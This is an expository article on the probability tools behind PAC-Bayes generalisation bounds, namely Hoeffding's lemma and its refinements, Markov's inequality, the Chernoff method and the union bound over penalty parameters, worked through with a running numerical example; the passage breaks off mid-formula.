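# Hoeffding's lemma, the Chernoff method and the union bound over penalty parameters in generalisation guarantees

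## What a generalisation guarantee says, and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a generalisation guarantee is a mathematical bound on how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on its training data. The error on new data is the one that matters, but nobody can compute it, because it is an average over unseen examples. Statistical learning theory offers several ways to bound it using the training error, which is easy to compute. One standard approach combines three tools from probability (Hoeffding's lemma, Markov's inequality and the union bound) to prove PAC-Bayes bounds. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It means that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a margin of error.

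### The setting

An example is a pair (X, Y) of an input, such as a photograph, and its correct label. Examples come from a distribution unknown to the learner. The learner receives a sample of n independent and identically distributed examples, which means that all n come from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. A predictor h assigns a label to every input, and a loss function measures how bad each prediction is with a number between 0 and 1. The 0-1 loss, the usual choice in classification, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

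Other losses are possible. The textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the example of a fire alarm whose owner loses 3,000,000 kroner if it misses a fire and 2,000 if it calls the fire brigade when there is no fire. Dividing both figures by 3,000,000 brings this loss into [0, 1] as well, so restricting losses to that range is harmless whenever there is a largest possible loss.

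Three quantities follow.

- The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example.
- The empirical risk r(h) is the average loss of h on the n examples of the sample.
- The gap is R(h) − r(h). A positive gap means that the sample flatters the predictor.

If we fix h before seeing the sample, the expectation of r(h) over all possible samples is exactly R(h), because for a fixed h an example in the sample is interchangeable with a future one. This requires future examples to come from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter, which no guarantee of this kind covers, however large the sample.

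### What the probability refers to

A guarantee is typically a bound of the form R(h) ≤ r(h) + B that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The margin B depends on n, some measure of complexity, and the confidence parameter δ, which is the probability of failure that the user will tolerate.

R(h) is a fixed number and only the sample is random, so the probability applies to the draw of the sample, not to where R(h) lies given the sample in hand. Seldin therefore recommends turning the inequality round: with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk r(h) does not fall more than B below R(h). A fair coin can come up heads 1,000 times in a row, and anyone who sees that happen will draw the wrong conclusion about the coin. The mathematics can only bound how often such accidents occur. If 1,000 research teams each draw their own sample and issue a certificate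 at δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of the certificates will be false, and a team with a false one cannot tell from its own data.

B is useful in practice only if the user can calculate it. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) distinguishes empirical bounds, whose right-hand side the user can compute, from oracle bounds, which compare the learned predictor with the best one available and so contain unknown risks. Only an empirical bound yields a numerical certificate, such as "risk at most 0.12, with probability at least 0.99". Even an empirical bound is vacuous if r(h) + B is 1 or more, since no loss exceeds 1.

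### Why a low training error proves nothing by itself

Learning means choosing h after looking at the sample, usually because r(h) is low, so the argument that r(h) is right on average no longer holds. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025), course notes on empirical risk minimisation (picking the predictor with the lowest r), explains that the chosen predictor depends on every example in the sample, so its losses on those examples are no longer independent of one another. A theorem about averages of independent variables therefore does not apply to them.

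Seldin gives an example in which the training error is useless as an estimate of the risk. A university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n randomly drawn students and may choose any mapping from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some mapping fits every student in the sample, so the training error is zero. But at least half of the students remain unseen, and on those the chosen mapping does no better than guessing. Its risk is therefore at least 1/4 on average, and this bound stays the same if the university and the sample grow in proportion.

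How much evidence a good fit provides depends on how many functions the learner could choose from. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where every number is one of 0 to 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0). The line f(x) = x fits, but so does the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which gives f(0) = 9. Of the 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, exactly 19 pass through the three points, one for each possible value of f(0). Some such polynomial would have fitted whatever the three labels had been, so finding one that fits is no evidence of anything. There are only 361 lines, and only one in 19 of the possible label triples can be fitted by a line, so finding a line that fits is at least a little surprising.

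The number of functions in a class is not enough to give a guarantee. Ebtekar and his co-authors point out that the cubic also belongs to a class of only 361 functions, those that begin x³ − 4x². Anyone who defines that class after seeing the data has used the answer to choose it, so every guarantee below requires the class, or a weighting of its members, to be fixed before the sample is drawn. The risk can also be high in a small class, because the class may contain no good predictor. In that case r(h) and R(h) are both high and the gap between them is small. A guarantee on the gap protects the user from being misled by the training error, but the user must still find a class that contains a good predictor.

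Testing on held-out data restores an unbiased estimate, but only for a predictor chosen without those data. If someone tests several candidates on the held-out data and keeps the best, that candidate's score is biased again.

### The running example

Alquier uses that last situation for a first numerical bound, and this report uses it as an example throughout. There are 100 classifiers, all fixed in advance. The best of them makes 260 mistakes on n = 1,000 examples, so its empirical risk under the 0-1 loss is 0.26. The confidence parameter is δ = 0.05 (Alquier writes ε for it). Alquier calls the 1,000 examples a test set, but in the theory they are the training sample, because they are used to choose the best classifier. The aim is to find an upper bound on that classifier's true risk.

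Suppose all 100 classifiers guessed by independent coin tosses, so that each had risk 0.5. On 1,000 examples, the lowest empirical risk among them would typically be about 0.46. On 10 examples, the chance that at least one of them made no more than one mistake would be about 66%. Selecting the best of 100 candidates therefore distorts the empirical risk mildly with 1,000 examples and severely with 10, and a useful guarantee has to reflect that difference.

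### Exponential moments

The method works with the exponential of the gap rather than the gap itself. For a random variable Z and a number s, the exponential moment is E[exp(sZ)], the expectation of e raised to the power sZ. As a function of s, it is called the moment generating function of Z because its first derivative at s = 0 is the mean of Z, its second derivative there is the mean of Z², and so on.

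Take a fair coin that pays ½ for heads and −½ for tails. The mean is zero. The exponential moment is

E[exp(sZ)] = ½·exp(s/2) + ½·exp(−s/2),

which is 1.13 at s = 1, 3.76 at s = 4 and about 74 at s = 10. The exponential inflates the winning outcome far more than it shrinks the losing one, and a larger s exaggerates the difference. An exponential moment that stays small is therefore strong evidence that large positive values of Z are rare.

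A classifier that guesses at random has risk ½ and loses 0 or 1 on each example, so its gap on a single example is ½ or −½ with equal probability, like the coin. On n examples the gap is the average of n such coins, and because they are independent, the exponential moment of the average is a product of n equal factors. At s = 100, this moment is about 2.6 × 10²¹ for a single example and about 3.5 for n = 1,000, as in the running example. Sample size enters the bound because averaging reduces the exponential moment.

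From here on, λ is the positive number that multiplies the gap in the exponent. We call it the penalty parameter, and the reason for the name will be clear after we state the bound.

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The method uses probability distributions over predictors so that the guarantee can cover a predictor chosen from the data. The user fixes the prior, π, before seeing the sample. The posterior, ρ, may depend on the sample in any way. *Bound to Disagree* describes ρ as the output of an algorithm that takes the data and the prior as inputs. The guarantee applies to the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from ρ.

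The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but they are misleading here. The posterior need not follow from the prior by Bayes' rule, and the prior need not represent anyone's beliefs. Seldin calls the prior an auxiliary construction. A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser but leaves it valid. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), such posteriors come in practice from optimising the bound.

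The price of moving from π to ρ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a finite set of predictors it is

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) · ln(ρ(h)/π(h)),

the average under the posterior of the log-ratio between the two. Let there be three predictors A, B and C, with prior weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A posterior with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has divergence 0.1·ln(0.2) + 0.8·ln(3.2) + 0.1·ln(0.4) = −0.161 + 0.931 − 0.092 = 0.678. Other posteriors cost more or less:

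| Posterior weights on A, B, C | KL divergence from the prior |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 (unchanged) | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.678 |
| 1, 0, 0 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| 0, 1, 0 | ln 4 = 1.386 |

If the user learns nothing from the sample, the penalty is zero. If the user puts all the weight on one predictor, the penalty is the logarithm of one over its prior weight, so it is smaller for A, which the prior favoured, than for B. If B and C do equally well on the sample, splitting the weight between them gives half the penalty of putting it all on B, with the same empirical risk. Seldin interprets this as a reward for avoiding choices that the data do not call for.

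The divergence is never negative, and it is not symmetric. Swapping the prior and posterior in the worked case changes it from 0.678 to 0.743. It is infinite if the posterior gives weight to a predictor that has zero prior weight. On a continuous set of predictors, such as all weight settings of a neural network, an integral replaces the sum. Any single setting has zero weight under a continuous prior, so the posterior has to be spread out for the divergence to be finite. In the running example, each classifier has prior weight 1/100, so a posterior that puts all its weight on one classifier has a finite divergence of ln 100, about 4.61.

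### The argument in outline

For a fixed predictor and a fixed λ, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the exponential moment of the predictor's gap by exp(λ²/(8n)), because the loss lies in [0, 1]. This bound is the same for every predictor, so it also holds for the average over the prior. The change-of-measure inequality then moves from the prior to whatever posterior the learner produces, and adds a KL divergence term. Markov's inequality turns the bound on the prior average into a statement that fails on at most a fraction δ of samples. A union bound over a finite grid of λ values means the user doesn't have to choose one value in advance.

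Before that final step, the result for a fixed λ is the following bound, which holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

average risk under ρ ≤ average empirical risk under ρ + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

λ is called a penalty parameter because it controls how heavily the bound penalises KL divergence. A small λ gives the KL divergence a large weight, while a large λ reduces that weight but increases the term λ/(8n). The λ that minimises the bound depends on the KL divergence, which depends on the data through the posterior. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), a survey, substitutes this data-dependent λ into a closely related bound and labels the result invalid.

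The trouble lies in the order of a few words.

*For each λ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds.* *With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all λ.*

Under the first sentence, each λ has its own set of samples on which the bound fails. Each set has probability at most δ, and the sets may differ. Under the second, a single set of probability at most δ contains the failures for every λ. For example, suppose the sample is one whole number from 1 to 20, all equally likely, and claim k is that the number is not k. Each claim holds with probability 0.95, but the probability that all twenty hold is zero. Someone who looks at the number before picking a claim can pick the false one every time.

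The posterior in the bound above can be chosen after seeing the data, because a single event covers all posteriors. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) indicates this in its own theorem with the word "simultaneously". However, λ must still be fixed before seeing the data. The simplest way to allow λ to be chosen afterwards from a grid of 20 values is to require the bound for each value to fail with probability at most 0.0025, instead of the 0.05 that would be enough for a single value.

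## Hoeffding's lemma: bounding the exponential moment of a bounded variable

The bound for a fixed λ contains the term λ/(8n), which depends on neither the predictor nor the data. It comes from a lemma that Wassily Hoeffding, a Finnish-American statistician, published in 1963. Let Z be a random variable that lies between a and b with probability one. Then for every real number s,

E[exp(s(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ exp(s²(b − a)²/8).

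The bound depends only on s and the length of the interval, not on the interval's position or how Z is distributed within it. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is exp(s²/8).

Hoeffding's inequality, which comes from the same paper as the lemma, bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded variables strays far from its mean. It follows from the lemma by Markov's inequality. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (2025) places the lemma at equation 4.16 of Hoeffding's paper and notes that writers often use the names Chernoff and Hoeffding for the same tail bound. A reader who sees "by Hoeffding" in a proof therefore has to check which result the author means. PAC-Bayes proofs need the lemma itself, because they average exponential moments over the prior before bounding any probability.

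### First proof: a chord above the exponential

Subtracting the mean from Z shifts the interval without changing its length, so we can assume Z has mean zero. Then a ≤ 0 ≤ b. If either endpoint is 0, Z is 0 with probability 1 and the lemma is trivial, so we can also assume a < 0 < b.

The exponential function is convex, which means that its graph between two points lies below the chord, the straight line joining them. Any z in [a, b] is a weighted average of the endpoints, with weight (b − z)/(b − a) on a and weight (z − a)/(b − a) on b. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) writes out the algebra line by line. Convexity then gives

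exp(sz) ≤ [(b − z)/(b − a)]·exp(sa) + [(z − a)/(b − a)]·exp(sb).

The right-hand side is linear in z, so its expectation depends on Z only through the mean, which is zero:

E[exp(sZ)] ≤ [b/(b − a)]·exp(sa) + [−a/(b − a)]·exp(sb).

This is the exponential moment of a variable that equals b with probability p = −a/(b − a) and a with probability 1 − p. That variable also has mean zero, and it has the largest exponential moment of all mean-zero variables in [a, b]. The chord argument works for any convex function, as Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) point out for symmetric intervals in *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds*. Hoeffding wrote it down only for the exponential.

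It remains to bound the moment of the two-point variable. Put u = s(b − a), so that sa = −pu and sb = (1 − p)u. The right-hand side above becomes exp(H(u)), where

H(u) = −pu + ln(1 − p + p·exp(u)).

Write q for the fraction p·exp(u)/(1 − p + p·exp(u)), which lies between 0 and 1. Differentiating twice gives H′(u) = q − p and H″(u) = q(1 − q). At u = 0 the fraction q equals p, so both H(0) and H′(0) are zero. The product q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, its value at q = 1/2. By Taylor's theorem, H(u) equals u²/2 times the value of H″ at some point between 0 and u, so

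H(u) ≤ (u²/2)·(1/4) = u²/8 = s²(b − a)²/8.

Raginsky and Sason (2012) give essentially this proof in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*. The 8 is the product of the 2 from Taylor's theorem and the 4 from the maximum value of q(1 − q), which is 1/4.

The proof loses tightness in two places, at the chord and at the bound of 1/4. A loss distributed uniformly over [0, 1] and a fair coin that takes the value 0 or 1 both have mean 1/2 and range 1.

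| s | Uniform loss, exact moment | Fair coin, exact moment | Hoeffding's lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.042 | 1.128 | 1.133 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 3.76 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 74.2 | 268,337 |

The third column exceeds the second because of the chord bound, and the fourth exceeds the third because of the 1/4 bound. At s = 10 the gap between the third and fourth columns is very large. This matters little in practice, because for an average of n losses the multiplier on each loss is λ/n. In the running example, the λ that minimises the fixed-λ bound is about 247, so the multiplier is about 0.25, well below the value of s in the first row of the table.

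### Second proof: the curvature is a variance

The second proof replaces the chord with a fact about variances. Let Z again have mean zero, and let ψ(s) = ln E[exp(sZ)] be the logarithm of its exponential moment. Its derivatives are

ψ′(s) = E[Z·exp(sZ)] / E[exp(sZ)],

ψ″(s) = E[Z²·exp(sZ)] / E[exp(sZ)] − ψ′(s)².

Multiplying the probability of each value z of Z by exp(sz)/E[exp(sZ)] gives another probability distribution, because the new weights are positive and sum to one. If s is positive, this distribution puts more weight on large values. Probabilists call this reweighting exponential tilting. In the formulas above, ψ′(s) is the mean of the tilted distribution and ψ″(s) is its variance.

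Tilting changes only the probabilities of the values, so the tilted variable still lies in [a, b]. Popoviciu's inequality (1935) bounds the variance of any such variable by (b − a)²/4. The variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number, so it is at most the mean squared distance from the midpoint of the interval. That distance is at most (b − a)²/4, because no point of the interval is more than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint. Since ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E[Z] = 0, Taylor's theorem gives ψ(s) ≤ (s²/2)·(b − a)²/4, which is the lemma.

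Both proofs involve the quantity q(1 − q), which is the variance of the tilted two-point variable when the interval has length 1. The second proof makes it easier to see how the lemma treats a variable with small variance. For example, a loss that is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.0099. Tilting with s = ln 99, about 4.6, multiplies the odds that the loss is 1 by 99. This makes the two values equally likely and raises the variance to 1/4, which is Popoviciu's upper bound. The lemma uses this bound for every s, including values near zero, where the tilted variance is still close to 0.0099.

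### From one loss to the average of n

Fix a predictor h before drawing the sample, so that its losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ on the n examples are independent. Each loss lies in [0, 1] and has mean R. The gap is an average of n terms,

R − r = (1/n)·[(R − ℓ₁) + … + (R − ℓₙ)],

so the exponential of λ times the gap is a product:

exp(λ(R − r)) = exp((λ/n)(R − ℓ₁)) · … · exp((λ/n)(R − ℓₙ)).

The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations. This is where the proof uses independence. Each factor is the exponential moment of a single centred loss with multiplier λ/n, and here boundedness enters: by the lemma, each factor is at most exp(λ²/(8n²)). Multiplying n of them gives

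E[exp(λ(R − r))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

The lemma also holds for negative s, so it covers R − ℓ as well as ℓ − R. The examples need not be identically distributed. When their distributions differ, the factors differ too, but each obeys the same bound, and R is then the average of the n expected losses. If the examples are not independent, the factorisation fails, but the lemma still applies to each loss conditionally on the earlier ones, provided the conditional means are controlled. If the losses are unbounded, the expectation on the left can be infinite.

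For a classifier that guesses by coin toss, the bound is almost exact when n = 1,000. At λ = 100 the true moment is 3.488 and the bound is 3.490, and at λ = 250 they are about 2,422 and 2,471. For a single example and λ = 100, the true moment is 2.6 × 10²¹, while the bound is exp(1,250), a number with 543 digits. The bound is tighter for an average over many examples because the multiplier on each loss is smaller.

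### A common slip: doubling the range

If a loss ℓ lies in [0, 1], the centred loss R − ℓ lies in [R − 1, R], an interval of length 1. Using the looser bounds −1 and 1 in the lemma gives a range of 2, and the exponent becomes 4λ²/(8n) = λ²/(2n), four times as large as necessary.

*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) has this larger constant. For a loss in [a, b], it bounds the log-moment by λ²(b − a)²/(2n), which is what the lemma gives if the centred loss has range 2(b − a). This inequality is true but weaker than the one with the correct range, so the paper's bounds are valid but looser than they need to be. The difference is clearest at λ = n, a choice the paper considers because the posterior minimising the bound then coincides with the Bayesian posterior for a suitable loss. The bound then contains an additive constant (b − a)²/2 that does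 not shrink with more data. For a loss in [0, 1] this constant is 0.5, so the bound can never show that a two-class classifier beats guessing. With the correct range, the constant is 0.125. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues, 2019), which Germain co-wrote, has λ²L²/(8n) for a loss between 0 and L, and the additive constant L²/8.

In the running example at λ = 250, the doubled range raises the bound on the exponential moment from 2,471 to its fourth power, about 3.7 × 10¹³. Choosing the best λ for each version limits the effect on the margin added to the empirical risk, which only doubles, from about 0.062 to about 0.123. Reducing the margin to 0.062 with the wrong constant would take 4,000 examples instead of 1,000.

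The same factor of 4 separates two inequalities in Raginsky and Sason's monograph. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent inputs that changes by a limited amount when one input changes. A result of this kind also follows from the older Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which puts each step of the argument in a symmetric interval [−d, d]. Raginsky and Sason show that each step lies in an interval of length d, whose position depends on the earlier inputs. One of their examples is equivalent to throwing n balls at random into n boxes and counting the empty ones, of which there are about n/e. The chance that the count differs from n/e by more than 2√n + 1 is at most 0.27 using the symmetric interval, and at most 0.0007 using the shorter one.

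The range really does double in one proof. An exercise in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) leads to a bound for variables in [a, b] through the hyperbolic cosine, and the usual form of that argument compares Z with an independent copy Z′. The difference Z − Z′ is symmetric about zero and lies between −(b − a) and b − a, so E[exp(s(Z − Z′))] equals E[cosh(s(Z − Z′))]. The inequality cosh(x) ≤ exp(x²/2) then gives the bound exp(s²(b − a)²/2). This proof is shorter than either of the two above, but its exponent is larger by the same factor of 4. Writing down both endpoints after centring helps to avoid the slip. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this in its proof of a conditional version of the lemma, where the endpoints are the mean minus b and the mean minus a, which differ by b − a.

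*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) presents proofs of Hoeffding's lemma, Hoeffding's inequality and McDiarmid's inequality in Lean 4, a programming language that verifies mathematical proofs. It also cites related work by Degenne, who added the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 2025, and by Affeldt and colleagues, who worked on concentration inequalities, including Hoeffding's, in the proof assistant Rocq. According to *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025), the definition behind Hoeffding's inequality in Mathlib also covers the conditional case, so it applies both to independent variables and to variables that depend on the past. Formal proof prevents false steps but not the doubled range, because exp(λ²/(2n)) is a correct upper bound and Lean would accept a proof of it.

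### How tight the constant is

No constant larger than 8 would work in the lemma's exponent, s²(b − a)²/8, for every variable in [a, b]. For small s, the logarithm of a centred variable's exponential moment is approximately s² times half its variance. A fair coin that takes the values a and b has variance (b − a)²/4, so after centring, its log-moment is approximately s²(b − a)²/8. Any smaller multiple of s² would therefore fail for this coin once s is close enough to zero.

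For other variables the lemma can be far from tight. The usual way to measure this is the variance proxy. A variable Z has variance proxy σ² if, for every real s,

E[exp(s(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2).

The right-hand side is the exponential moment of a normal variable with variance σ². Variables that have a finite variance proxy are called sub-Gaussian. By Hoeffding's lemma, (b − a)²/4 is a variance proxy for every variable with values in [a, b]. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, recall that a proxy is never smaller than the variance, and study when the smallest proxy equals it.

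They show that the best proxy equals the variance for the uniform distribution on any number of equally spaced points. For a loss that takes the values 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 with equal probability, both are 0.125, half the lemma's value. Symmetry alone does not guarantee equality. If a loss is 0 or 1 with probability p each and ½ otherwise, Atouani and colleagues find that the best proxy equals the variance when p is at least 1/6 and exceeds it when p is smaller. They also provide a Python package that computes the best proxy for many common distributions.

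The 0-1 loss is the most important loss for classification. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (Arbel et al., 2019) shows that the optimal proxy variance of a 0-1 variable equals its variance only if its mean is 1/2. At any other mean the variable is skewed, so the log of its exponential moment has a term proportional to s³ after the variance term. This term is positive for one sign of s, and on that side the exponential moment rises above that of a normal variable with the same variance.

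### Refinements that use the position of the mean

The chord proof ends by replacing q(1 − q) with 1/4, whatever the value of p. A sharper bound is possible if one keeps track of p, which records where the mean lies between the endpoints. Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul stated the best symmetric version in 1998, in work on approximate probabilistic inference. For a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with p not equal to 1/2, and every real s,

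E[exp(s(Z − p))] ≤ exp(s²·(1 − 2p)/(4·ln((1 − p)/p))).

As p approaches 1/2, the factor multiplying s² tends to 1/8, so the bound approaches Hoeffding's. The chord argument extends it to any variable Z in [a, b], with p = (E[Z] − a)/(b − a) and an extra factor (b − a)² in the exponent. Kearns and Saul only sketched the proof, and others completed it later. Schlemm (2014), in *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions*, gave a direct proof and showed that the log-moment divided by s² has a single peak, at s = 2·ln((1 − p)/p), which an earlier proof had left open. Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif note that the same coefficient appears in Hoeffding's 1963 paper, in a tail bound for averages with mean below 1/2.

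For the loss that is 1 with probability 0.01, the Kearns–Saul proxy is 0.107. This is less than half of Hoeffding's 0.25 but still almost eleven times the variance. By Schlemm's formula, the required proxy peaks at s = 9.2, so no smaller number works for all s. With 1,000 examples, that peak corresponds to λ = 9,200, about 37 times the value needed in the running example. For a user who never takes λ above 250, the proxy is larger than necessary because it also has to cover these larger values.

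Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif remove this looseness with a version of the inequality that only has to hold for a limited window of multipliers. If the window includes the peak, the best coefficient is the Kearns–Saul one. Otherwise, it is the log-moment at the edge of the window divided by s² there. For p = 0.01 and multipliers between −0.25 and 0.25, the proxy falls from 0.107 to 0.0108, close to the variance of 0.0099.

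A risk bound needs only one sign of s. The dangerous event is that r falls below R, so the variable of interest is R − ℓ, with a positive multiplier. When the risk is small, this variable usually sits slightly above zero and occasionally drops far below it, so its interval [R − 1, R] extends further to the left than to the right. Hertz (2020), in *Improved Hoeffding's Lemma and Hoeffding's Tail Bounds*, improves the lemma in exactly this case. If Z has mean zero and lies in [a, b] with −a > b, then for every s > 0,

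E[exp(sZ)] ≤ exp(s²·|a|·b/2).

The proof changes one line of the chord argument. As u increases from 0, the fraction q rises from p towards 1. If −a > b, then p is above 1/2, so q moves away from 1/2 and q(1 − q) is largest at u = 0, where it equals p(1 − p). Replacing 1/4 by p(1 − p) gives Hertz's bound. For a loss with risk R below 1/2, the product |a|·b is R(1 − R), which is the variance of a 0-1 loss with that risk. Skewness helps here because a risk bound does not use the sign of s that makes the best two-sided proxy larger than this variance. Hertz presents the observation as unnoticed since 1963, but Raginsky and Sason's monograph already contains an equivalent bound, which it credits to Berend and Kontorovich.

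The next table compares the bounds on E[exp(λ(R − r))] for a classifier with risk 0.01, with n = 1,000 and λ = 250.

| Bound | Variance proxy | Bound on the exponential moment |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.25 | 2,471 |
| Kearns–Saul, all multipliers | 0.107 | 28 |
| Kearns–Saul, multipliers up to 0.25 | 0.0108 | 1.40 |
| Hertz | 0.0099 | 1.36 |
| Exact value | – | 1.33 |

The benefit shrinks as the risk approaches 1/2. At a risk of 0.26, Hertz's proxy is 0.192 and the Kearns–Saul proxy is 0.229. The margin scales with the square root of the proxy, so it would fall by about 12% with Hertz's bound and 4% with the Kearns–Saul bound. Above a risk of 1/2, Hertz's bound does not apply to R − ℓ, and the Kearns–Saul bound is the better choice. For example, a classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes has a risk of 0.9, for which the Kearns–Saul proxy is 0.182.

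Fan (2021), in *New-Type Hoeffding's Inequalities and Application in Tail Bounds*, instead uses higher moments of the variable. In the simplest case, this halves the exponent in Hertz's version of the lemma but introduces a leading factor of up to 2 when |a| ≥ b. Fan describes this as a trade-off that depends on the application. For averages of many losses it is unfavourable, because the factor is multiplied in once for each loss. With a fair coin and n = 1,000, the factor becomes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, while halving the exponent at λ = 250 reduces the bound only by a factor of about 50. The new bound is tighter only when the multiplier per example exceeds about 3.3, which here means λ above 3,300.

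A more basic difficulty with using the Kearns–Saul and Hertz bounds in generalisation guarantees is that they require some knowledge of R, the quantity the guarantee is meant to bound. For Hertz's bound, an upper limit on the risk would be enough if it were known in advance and below 1/2, because R(1 − R) increases until R = 1/2. But a PAC-Bayes proof averages over the whole prior, and a prior over the weights of an untrained neural network puts probability on many predictors that do no better than guessing. Hoeffding's bound applies to every predictor, whatever its risk. Bounds that use the exact moment of a coin flip recover much of the precision lost at low risk by keeping R inside the exponential and solving for it at the end.

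## Markov's inequality and the Chernoff method: from a moment to a tail bound

For a predictor fixed before the sample is drawn, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of exp(λ(R − r)) over all possible samples by exp(λ²/(8n)). A user has only one sample, though, and wants to know the chance that r falls far below R on it. Markov's inequality converts the bound on the average into a bound on that probability.

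### Markov's inequality

If X is a random variable that is never negative, then for every t > 0,

P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X]/t.

For the proof, let I equal 1 when X ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Then X ≥ t·I in both cases, and taking expectations gives E[X] ≥ t·P(X ≥ t).

For example, if nobody has a negative income, at most a tenth of the population can earn ten times the average or more. Equality holds only if X takes no values other than 0 and t, which here means that a tenth of the population earns exactly ten times the average and everyone else earns nothing. Sutherland (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, notes that the inequality is due to Pafnuty Chebyshev, Markov's doctoral supervisor.

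The gap R − r can be negative, so Markov's inequality does not apply to it directly. It does apply to any positive, non-decreasing function f of the gap. If a variable Z is at least x, then f(Z) is at least f(x), so

P(Z ≥ x) ≤ E[f(Z)]/f(x).

*Operational Interpretations of the Chernoff Inequality* (Freedman, 2019) treats the choice of f as an optimisation problem. The Chernoff method restricts f to exponentials f(z) = exp(λz) with λ > 0 and picks the λ that gives the smallest bound.

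### The linear form

Put X = exp(λ(R − r)) and t = exp(λ²/(8n))/δ. By the lemma, E[X]/t is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

exp(λ(R − r)) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

R ≤ r + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

This is the fixed-λ bound from the introduction, without its KL term. With a single predictor, the prior and posterior both put all their weight on it, so the KL divergence is zero.

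As λ grows, the first term after r increases and the second, which accounts for the confidence level, decreases. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, their sums are as follows.

| λ | λ/(8n) | ln(1/δ)/λ | Margin above r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.060 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 155 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| 250 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.068 |

Every row is a valid guarantee on its own, provided that the user settles on the row before drawing the sample.

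### The optimised form

The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

λ = √(8n·ln(1/δ)).

Substituting this value gives Hoeffding's inequality in the form that learning theory uses most:

R ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The best λ depends only on n and δ. The user knows both before seeing any data, so they can choose this λ without loosening the bound. It is about 155 in the table. The value quoted earlier for the running example, 247, is larger because it also accounts for choosing among 100 classifiers. If λ is too large or too small by a factor of 2, the margin increases by only 25%.

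Many textbooks run the calculation in the other order. Alquier fixes a gap s and asks how likely it is that the true gap exceeds it. For a loss in [0, 1], Markov's inequality and the lemma give

P(R − r ≥ s) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n) − λs).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ns, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives the same margin as before. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) goes from the linear form to the optimised one and describes the result as Hoeffding's inequality "inside out". PAC-Bayes proofs follow the same order because they need the linear form with λ still free.

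Suppose one classifier from the running example had been the only candidate from the start, and it made 260 mistakes on the 1,000 examples. With probability at least 0.95, its risk is then at most 0.26 + 0.039 = 0.299. The bound does not cover the best of 100 candidates, because that classifier was chosen using the same sample.

For a loss with range b − a, the margin is (b − a) times as large as on the unit scale. In Seldin's fire alarm example, the largest loss is 3,000,000 kroner, so a margin of 0.039 on the unit scale is about 116,000 kroner, 58 times the cost of a false call to the fire brigade. A guarantee that looks tight after rescaling may therefore be useless for deciding whether to buy the alarm.

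The same argument applied to r − R bounds the gap from the other side. Allowing each bound to fail with probability δ/2 makes both hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and raises the margin from 0.039 to √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.043.

### Keeping the two ingredients apart

The Markov step and Hoeffding's lemma do separate jobs, and van Erven's presentation makes this visible. He applies Markov's inequality to exp(−λr) before he assumes any upper limit on the loss. This bounds a stand-in for the risk,

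M = −(n/λ)·ln E[exp(−(λ/n)·ℓ)],

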